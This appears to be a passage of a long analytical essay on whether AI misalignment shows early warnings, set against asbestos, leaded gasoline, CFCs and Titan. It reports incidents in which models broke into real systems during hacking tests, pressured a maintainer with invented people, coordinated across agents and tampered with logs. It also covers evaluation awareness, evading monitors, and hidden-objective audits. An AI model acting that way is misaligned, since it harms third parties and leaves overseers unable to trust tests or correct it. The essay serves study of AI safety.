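The reader's picture fits the numerical example better, since training in that example removed some faults and hid others. But the example can't settle the dispute, because the outcome depends on how much damage the 30 hidden faults could do.

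Another commenter agreed that developers must succeed on the first attempt where failure would be fatal, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier attempts. The two claims are easy to confuse.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, agrees that trial and error will probably fail but argues that no one can be sure it will. It imagines a company with an AI system called Yunna, roughly as capable as a team of a thousand brilliant people. The company has trained Yunna, imperfectly, to accept correction and shutdown. Yunna reasons in readable, ordinary language, and specialists examine its internal workings and set traps for it.

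The post then sorts Wentworth's reasons for failure into three groups and guesses how likely each is to cause disaster:

- a sudden jump in capability, 25%
- deception or hidden problems, 50%
- confusion about what people want or are measuring, 70%

If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The post presents these figures as tentative. If companies that avoided one risk tended to avoid the others too, the chance could be as high as 30%.

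Wentworth replied that training would reward Yunna for sounding as if it had searched its own mind for bad intentions, whether or not it had done so. The post's author compared the problem to testing whether a student understands algebra. A few right answers could come from cheating or memorized tricks, but harder questions, essays and a closely watched exam room gradually make those explanations less likely. Wentworth thinks people who rely on indirect evidence like this are usually wrong about what they are measuring.

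The algebra comparison works better for ability than for motive. A student who keeps solving new equations clearly can solve them, but a system may keep accepting correction only because someone is watching. The author's position still seems more reasonable than Wentworth's near-certainty, because weak evidence from many different tests can add up if the tests do not all fail in the same way.

### Which historical mechanisms carry over

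Asbestos diseases stayed hidden because they take decades to develop. A misaligned AI system might also behave well for years, but the delay would depend on its opportunities rather than on a fixed biological process. Carlsmith suggested that such a system could go on cooperating long after release, until some disruption made seizing power worth the risk. Waiting might therefore not reveal the problem, although it eventually did with asbestos. But researchers can try to stage a tempting opportunity in an afternoon, while there was no way to make mesothelioma appear sooner.

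The lost baseline of leaded gasoline has the weakest counterpart in AI alignment. Researchers who studied lead could not raise the same children again without it. AI developers lack a model they know to be aligned, but they can keep old models and train new ones, changing only one part of the training. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 4.5 when it found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to notice when it was being tested. If almost everyone uses AI, it may become difficult to measure how AI affects its users, but that is a different hazard from misalignment.

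The ozone case, in which scientists had the wrong expectations, is closer. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees someone run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. To him, this looks no more dangerous than a magic ritual until the mixture explodes. An adviser could warn him, but the lord would need to know a lot of chemistry to tell a good warning from a bad one. AI researchers could likewise be watching for the wrong kind of failure.

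Wrong expectations can also make a hazard look worse than it is. One critic argues that pessimists expected intelligent machines to pursue goals ruthlessly, but that today's models behave much more like people.

The closest historical counterpart is the mortgage boom before 2008, when rising house prices kept defaults low while bad loans accumulated. Training an AI system against visible faults similarly reduces the number of faults developers see. Greater capability can reduce that number further if a more capable system is also better at predicting what people will catch.

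But the growth of debt made other signs stronger, and AI may have a similar second source of evidence in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but is not clearly better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. At level 7 of the ten-level scale, some systems could learn to avoid that thought too. And if developers trained a model until their inspection tools found nothing wrong, they would risk repeating the executive's mistake with better tools.

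### What is different about AI

Unlike asbestos, an AI system may act differently when it can tell it is being tested. Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators uncovered the scheme by testing cars on the road and working out how the software carried it out. AI developers may be unable to do either, since they can't safely give a system a real chance to overpower humanity and may not understand what is happening inside it.

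Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need a system to reject catastrophic options, but they can never safely test it by offering it one, so they have to infer what it would do from how it behaves in safer situations. Car makers, by contrast, can run crash tests.

Other differences make AI easier to study than any of the historical hazards. Researchers can copy a model, run it thousands of times from the same starting point, change one detail and compare the results. They can examine its internal workings while it runs. They can also create the hazard on purpose to study it, whereas doctors could not have given people asbestos to learn what it did.

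Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes "model organisms", AI models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned to see how easily misalignment arises and which remedies work. The name comes from the fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are convenient. Hubinger values these models because researchers know what is wrong with them and can therefore tell whether a remedy has worked.

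Model organisms could also test premise 3. One team could build many flawed models and measure how much training it takes to remove each flaw. A second team, without knowing the flaws, could try to find them. If the second team more often missed the flaws that took more training to remove, that would be evidence that problems that are harder to fix also tend to be harder to detect. But the study would leave out any flaws the first team hadn't thought of, much as atmospheric chemists before 1985 would not have thought to include reactions on polar clouds in a study of ozone loss.

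### Whether the hard part has begun

Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that developers have mostly not yet faced the problems that are expected to make alignment hard. One such problem is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. Hubinger writes that people can still read what today's models do and judge whether it is a problem, even if they need help with the longest records.

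One part of alignment is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would be catastrophic, and he looked at them again in late 2025.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in 2024 | Assessment in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, the first stage of training | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
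| Later training that brings out a misaligned "persona", or character the model can play | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which rewards gaining resources and power | 20–25% | Hardly met so far |

Hubinger also explains why misaligned personas might become harder to detect. A weak model can imitate a villainous robot from fiction better than a real superintelligence, so training tends to select fictional characters, which do conspicuous things such as blackmail. A stronger model could play a convincing superintelligence, and a misaligned character of that kind would hide its aims much better. This argument supports premise 3 without relying on a definition, but it concerns problems that come with greater capability, and so far it is a prediction.

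Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Several new models cheated or lied in tests in early 2025, which made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo that "didn't age well". Simple changes to training then removed much of the bad behavior. Leike's team also examined the model's internals to estimate how much its awareness of being tested had distorted the results, and judged the effect minor compared with the progress. This is some evidence that training had not merely hidden the faults, at least in Anthropic's models.

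Leike agrees with Hubinger about what remains to be solved. He says developers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test they can't look at or fully trust.

Leike and Hubinger differ over how much of that problem people must solve themselves. Leike thinks people need only build an AI researcher that is about as good as a human one and trustworthy enough to work on aligning its successors. Human alignment researchers could check its work because it would be in their own field. Hubinger supports the plan but doubts it is enough. Aligning the AI researcher may require solving some of the hard problems first, and a race between companies may leave the AI researcher too little time.

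A reader of Leike's post raised the further concern that copies of one model, or closely related models, may share the same errors of judgment. Human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes. Shared errors could affect a whole body of research without causing any disagreement that would reveal them.

Hubinger and Leike were judging the models of late 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Leike warned that once AI systems do most AI research, capabilities might improve so fast that people would have little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

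## What AI systems have shown so far

When Hubinger and Leike gave their views on current models, most known misbehavior had happened in tests. In 2026, several models did real damage outside of testing. These incidents are the most direct evidence so far on premise 3, that harder alignment problems give fewer early signs, although nobody yet knows whether a hard or an easy problem caused them.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

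AI companies test their models' ability to attack computers using "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and find a secret piece of data. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a model broke into somebody's real system during such an exercise. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

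| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system | Decided after many checks that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
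| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and deleted a user's account | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's data | Assumed that the machine was part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task |

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal any of this and no sign of goals beyond the exercise. It blamed recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. To examine this, researchers replayed parts of the incidents with and without altering the evidence. Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays, in 23% when a notice said access was forbidden, and in none after an explicit instruction. Mythos 5 was harder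 to stop. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a separate case, described in its *Incident Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

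In the UK case, unlike Anthropic's four, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless when somebody challenged the malicious code. Anthropic's finding of no concealment is therefore true of its own four incidents but not of Mythos 5 in general.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

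A larger incident occurred at OpenAI over a week in July 2026, while about 1,200 of its agents were taking a hacking test in separate, supposedly isolated environments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the agents found a way to exchange messages. They used the messages to help each other cheat, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Greenblatt (2026), whose organization investigated the incident with METR. Some also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

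### How people noticed

These tests were designed to measure hacking ability, not to detect misalignment. AISI found its case because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. They shut everything down within an hour.

Anthropic took longer. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, a January break-in that staff came across in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

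In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed, but said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into a stranger's machine in January, but nobody knew. METR's statement was still accurate, because it concerned public use and the break-in happened during a test of an unfinished version. However, a model may have no recorded incidents because nobody has looked in the right place.

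Anthropic's pre-release checks gave only a faint sign of how misaligned Mythos 5 was. The company had trained two versions. One was trained on tasks that were impossible by design, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The other did not get this training and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version more useful, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behavior. Like the small studies of lead and IQ, the tests could not distinguish a real difference from chance.

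A short check also tends to miss problems that need time to develop. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behavior appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

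Mythos 5's biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. That system would have missed this incident, though it would have caught the other two that Anthropic tested. This is a small example of what premise 2 requires, because the same fault made the model more harmful and made the harm harder to detect. Anthropic's other safeguards would have stopped Mythos 5, but Anthropic had switched them off for the exercise.

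### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows how many faults real AI systems have, so real incidents cannot show what share of them people find. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given known faults.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorers that developers use in training, including by exploiting the scorers' known errors, and to avoid revealing this aim. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using the training data and the model's internal workings as well as conversations with it. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

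AI investigators did less well on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that a single automated investigation found the hidden objective about 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Those agents ran on 2025 models, so agents running on today's models would probably do better, but today's models might also be better at hiding an objective.

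These results show that auditors can find a hidden objective and that access matters a great deal. They do not show how often auditors would find one that arose by accident, partly because anyone who joins such an exercise has good reason to expect that there is something to find.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness seems to increase with a model's size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured how well a simple statistical test could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, using only the model's internal activity. The test worked better on larger models. However, a model can contain this information without acting on it.

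Anthropic has a measure that is more closely tied to behavior. An AI investigator inspects a model's internal activity during an automated audit, and an AI judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that the following shares of audit transcripts reached that score.

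| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the behavior of Mythos 5.2, or even in which direction. Leike's team had judged the effect to be minor in late 2025, but that was for an earlier model.

Noticing a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Anthropic built a simulated version of its incidents in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so some of those runs may exaggerate what the models would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat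 such behavior as important evidence, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized they were being evaluated.

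The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company also relies on monitoring during training and internal use, and on AI agents that search for misbehavior. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, had mostly about the same alignment scores as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An unchanged score is weaker evidence of good behavior when the model is more likely to have recognized the test.

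Two tests comparing GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave opposite results. OpenAI built one after the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in a different set of simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have thought the problem was solved. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

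### What quiet tests prove

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four Claude models would sabotage safety research and found no case in which one started to do so unprompted. When the models had to continue work that already contained sabotage, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and the others did so in 0% to 4%. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* adds that the models' awareness of being tested may have lowered these rates.

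How reassuring such a result should be depends on how likely it would have been if alignment were hard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, and that tests would be quiet 80% of the time if it is easy. Call the chance of quiet tests if it is hard *q*. After a quiet result, Bayes' rule gives

probability that alignment is hard = 0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7 × 0.8)

If hard problems stay quiet only 20% of the time, the probability of the hard case after a quiet test is 0.06/0.62, or about 10%. If they stay quiet 60% of the time, it is 0.18/0.74, or about 24%. At 80%, a quiet test doesn't change the probability. Above 80%, it makes the hard case slightly more likely, because systems that are easy to align would then show some noise more often than hard ones.

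The experiments with a planted objective give a rough idea of *q*, the chance that auditors report no problem in the hard case. Suppose auditors catch a share *d* of hard problems and raise a false alarm 20% of the time, whether or not there is a problem. In the hard case, they report no problem only if they miss the real one and raise no false alarm, so *q* = 0.8 × (1 − *d*).

| Share of hard problems caught (*d*) | Chance of quiet tests if alignment is hard (*q*) | Chance that alignment is hard after a quiet test |
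|---|---|---|
| 75%, like the four human teams | 20% | 10% |
| 42%, like the combined AI investigations | 46% | 20% |
| 25% | 60% | 24% |
| 13%, like a single AI investigation | 70% | 27% |

The first row relies on four teams and one planted objective, so it would be rash to assume that real audits do as well.

With *q* at 60%, five independent quiet tests would reduce the 30% to about 9%. If all five have the same blind spot, they count as one test, and the figure falls only to 24%. Evaluation awareness could be such a blind spot, because a model that recognizes one artificial situation may well recognize the others.

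### What the actual record proves

In 2025 and 2026, models misbehaved in conspicuous ways and mostly made little effort to hide it. Some of this misbehavior became less common after changes to training. Nobody has found a model pursuing a secret long-term aim of its own. Applying the same rule to this evidence also requires guessing how likely it would be if alignment were easy and how likely it would be if alignment were hard.

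The first two rows below use the earlier assumption that easy alignment would give quiet tests 80% of the time. The other 20% is split into 15% for a mixed record like the real one and 5% for something worse. The last two rows are based on the assumption that easy alignment would usually produce a mixed record.

| Chance of this record if alignment is easy | Chance of this record if alignment is hard | Chance that alignment is hard, starting from 30% |
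|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% (hard problems usually show) | 53% |
| 15% | 30% (hard problems usually stay quiet) | 46% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% |

The first two results are close together. On those assumptions, the incidents are alarming but are poor evidence about premise 3, because they are almost as likely if hard problems tend to stay hidden as if they tend to become visible.

How often an easily aligned system would still go badly wrong matters much more, and the 15% figure for this seems too low. Companies run these models hundreds of millions of times, sometimes on impossible tasks with safeguards off and a faulty setup, so a few serious failures would be likely even if ordinary training could correct them. However, models from several companies have behaved similarly, which makes it harder to dismiss the failures as one developer's bad luck. Someone who started at 30%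 should probably stay close to that based on the incidents alone.

### Early signs, or only the crude ones

An optimist can say that the warning signs are appearing early and are easy to see. Mythos 5 wrote out its excuses where people could read them, and an ordinary software maintainer spotted its malicious code. Anthropic calls its incidents "valuable warning shots" and thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific faults. Some evidence for this comes from a test in which an AI judge scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. Older production models mostly averaged between 4 and 6, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely before the incidents, so the improvement is unlikely to result from training models to pass this test.

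A pessimist can accept all of this and reply that people are catching only the failures that are easy to catch. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives a reason for this pessimism. In laboratory experiments, researchers have induced models to try to kill their operators, but nobody can tell how much of this was strategy and how much was role-play. Engineers can therefore dismiss each case, and may usually be right to do so. The supplement also predicts that overseers will stop seeing such signs as models get better at recognizing tests, even if the underlying tendency remains.

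How these incidents were discovered somewhat supports the pessimist's view. In its large search, Anthropic looked first for signs of internet access, which works well for finding break-ins but poorly for finding a model that quietly does worse work than it could. Finding no other serious cases is therefore little evidence about subtle faults. GPT-6 Astra also passed its developer's new test but did worse on someone else's, as the pessimist would predict. But the incidents refute the stronger claim that misaligned models would show no sign of misalignment until they could cause a catastrophe.

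The most direct way to separate the two readings would be to weaken a model's internal representation of being tested and then repeat the test. If newer models behaved just as well, their improvement would be genuine, at least in the situations tested. If their misbehavior returned, earlier tests that found little misbehavior would have to be discounted. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for not publishing an estimate from this kind of test for the model most aware of being tested.

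Researchers could also search old transcripts again as their tools improve. If each better search found subtler misconduct from models that had seemed well behaved, the crude failures would have been only the most visible part of the problem. Finding nothing new would favor the optimist, provided the same searches could find faults that researchers had planted in the transcripts. In 2026 people mostly learned of the worst behavior after it had reached real systems, so it would also be a good sign if audits before release began to predict which models would later cause trouble. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 failed to do this.

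## Whether a late warning leaves time to respond

In 2026, people discovered AI misbehavior only after it had reached real systems. Whether such a late discovery still helps depends on premise 4, that late signs leave too little time to respond. We can test this premise against the historical cases because we know roughly when each warning came and how long people took to act on it.

### How long the responses took

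| Hazard | First credible warning | Broad scientific agreement | Binding action | Years from warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: lung scarring | 1898 | 1930 | 1931, British dust rules | 33 |
| Asbestos: cancers | 1935 | about 1964 | 1999, British ban takes effect | 64 |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | about 1980 | mid-1970s, first US limits | about 50 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
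| Debt before 2008 | 2002 | after the crash | 2010, US banking law | 8 |

Asbestos has two rows because the warnings about scarring and cancer came decades apart. The dates of scientific agreement are rough judgments, and the actions range from partial limits to a full ban. The banking law, the Dodd–Frank Act, came two years after the crisis.

For asbestos and leaded gasoline, nearly all the delay came after the first warning. Lucy Deane reported on asbestos dust just before the industry began its rapid growth, and the Surgeon General questioned GM about lead the year before leaded gasoline went on sale. For CFCs, most of the delay came before the warning. Companies had sold them for about four decades before Molina and Rowland's calculation, and governments then took 13 years to agree on limits.

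A hazard is unseen while nobody has evidence of it, and unheeded when somebody has the evidence but the people with the power to act do nothing. Better instruments help only with unseen hazards. The cancers caused by asbestos were unseen until the 1930s, but they were unheeded for most of the 35 years between Selikoff's study and the British ban. The Dutch estimate is that a ban at the start of that period would have spared about two-thirds of the victims in the Netherlands.

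Leaded gasoline is harder to classify. Henderson had predicted the harm by 1925, but nobody measured it well in ordinary children until the 1970s, so officials could say they were waiting for evidence. They lacked it partly because they had left the research to the companies that sold the additive.

A late warning may be early enough if people can act on it within months, but even an earlier one might be wasted if they take decades to act on a clear warning.

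### How governments acted on CFCs

Governments first acted on CFCs before anyone had measured any damage. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used them, based on Molina and Rowland's theory. The ban did not cover refrigerators, and most other countries kept selling CFC sprays.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to cooperate on research and protect the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the member countries agreed to phase them out completely.

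The 1990 change mattered because CFCs last so long. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of 50 years. If factories release it at a constant rate for 20 years, the air then holds 1 − e^(−20/50), or 33%, of the amount it would eventually hold at that rate. Halving the releases would lower that eventual amount to 50% of the original figure, still above the 33% already there, so the gas would keep building up for decades, though more slowly.

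Sources disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole influenced these agreements. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention two months before Farman and his colleagues published the Halley Bay record, so AI Impacts can't be right to list it as a result of the discovery. AI Impacts also lists the Montreal Protocol as a result, which is more plausible, but Bhartia and McPeters doubt it. They write that plans to phase out the chemicals had started before the discovery, and that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing.

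Bhartia and McPeters do think the hole made the public and officials much more willing to accept the phase-out, which affected a multibillion-dollar industry. Pictures of the hole helped. At a meeting in Salzburg in August 1985, Rowland borrowed NASA's first map of it and gave the map to the *New York Times*, which published it that November. Similar images soon appeared worldwide.

Nobody can say what governments would have done without the ozone hole. But theory alone had led to a partial ban and an agreement to cooperate before the hole was discovered, so negotiators already had a framework. They signed the Montreal Protocol in the same year that scientists settled the cause of the hole. The treaty didn't prevent the hole, but it came early enough to let the ozone layer recover.

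### What the Titan's sensors recorded

The loss of the submersible Titan shows that people can waste plenty of time after a warning. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes how OceanGate, the Titan's operator, fitted the carbon-fiber hull with strain gauges and acoustic sensors. When critics said the hull would fail, the company replied that it was monitoring the hull.

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull. He said monitoring was not enough, because the final failure could happen in milliseconds, and he refused to authorize tests with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. OceanGate fired him. Two months later a group of outside experts sent the company a letter warning of disaster.

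The gauges recorded the permanent change in strain in July 2022, eleven months before the hull imploded. OceanGate could have stopped diving the next day. Instead it made a few more deep dives, which went well and may have made the reading look harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs are of little use to people who cannot interpret them.

People can decide in advance what they will do if a signal appears, even if they can't interpret it. Nobody at OceanGate understood the reading, but the company did not need a mature theory of carbon fiber to scan the hull before carrying people, as Lochridge had asked. A rule against diving after any unexplained permanent change would also have kept the passengers ashore.

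Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that AI developers have nothing as informative as a hull scan. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, describes the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable materials. Six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the moon succeeded.

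They wrote in August 2025 that AI companies respond to unexpected behavior by retraining the model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. That is less true since the 2026 break-ins, which Anthropic replayed with altered evidence and blamed partly on a training decision. Still, NASA's engineers could replace a wire and a cooling line, while developers who change a model's training cannot be nearly as sure what else they have changed.

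### Whether warning shots lead to action

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argues against relying on a warning shot to make people act when they have ignored quieter signs. In early 2021, Soares advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. The test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadly to study them.

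Soares thought this was an easy test, because COVID-19 had just killed millions of people, few researchers had a stake in this work, and governments often funded it themselves. Yet no global ban followed. With AI, far larger economic interests oppose restrictions, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expects governments to respond well to an AI warning shot therefore has to explain why they would do better than after COVID-19.

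Several readers objected that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments can handle one problem well and another badly. One listed cases in which governments took strong action, sometimes before any harm. These included fixing computers before the year 2000, tracking asteroids, and helping to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War through the United States' Nunn–Lugar program. The same reader thought a government's response depends on things like whether decision-makers feel personally at risk, whether they have options ready, and how suddenly the harm arrives.

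A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of those problems, so governments would need to do better than their best past performance. This changes the claim, because governments might respond strongly to a warning shot and still fall short of what a very hard alignment problem requires.

Another reader, who works on policy, said that activists normally expect major legislation to take 6 to 10 years. An eight-year, $100 million campaign had helped win a law allowing Medicare, the US health program for older people, to negotiate drug prices. By that standard, Soares was judging pandemic policy too early. But an eight-year campaign would be little help if an AI warning came two years before the disaster.

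Some responses have been much faster. AI Impacts notes that in 1990, a year after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States passed a law that phased in double hulls for tankers. In 1974, two years after the public learned that researchers had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, with untreated syphilis, Congress passed a law that led to review boards for research on people. However, AI Impacts was collecting events that had prompted policy changes, so we can't tell from its list how often events like these lead to new policy.

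The response may also address the wrong problem. After the British government announced in March 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in many European countries and contributed to a moratorium. AI Impacts rates the disease's relevance to those crops as low. Soares's critic cites the response to the September 11 attacks as a case of decisive government action, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to do so.

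They expect AI disasters to be just as easy to misread. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a visible disaster would probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used one to create a deadly virus, AI companies could argue that the real danger was misuse, and that they should hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics.

People may not agree that a warning shot has happened. A comment on the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. The 2026 incidents fit both descriptions, since Anthropic called its own cases warning shots but also thinks current training can probably correct the faults.

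Both sides of this debate recommend preparation. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another forum post, argues that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warning shots looks weaker than it did, but that almost nobody is working out what to do when one comes. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to use it. The ozone treaties support them on this point, because negotiators were already at work when the maps of the hole appeared.

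### How AI's pace changes the available time

The 13 years that governments took to act on CFCs would be a very long time in AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks on the assessment, had access to internal data, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

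*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

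The speed-up surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

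A faster pace shortens the time between a warning and the point of no return. Suppose a warning appears when AI still needs a certain amount of progress, measured in years at the old pace, before harm becomes irreversible. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the remaining time is half as long. If it starts at double and then doubles again every year, the progress made in *T* years is

2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

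Setting this equal to the progress still needed gives the last column.

| Progress still needed, in years at the old pace | Time left at double the pace | Time left if the pace also doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 2 years and 2 months |

The American ban on CFC sprays took four years from the first warning. A response that quick would be in time in only one of the four cases, the one where ten years of progress are still needed and the pace stays at double. A response as slow as the Montreal Protocol would be too late in all four.

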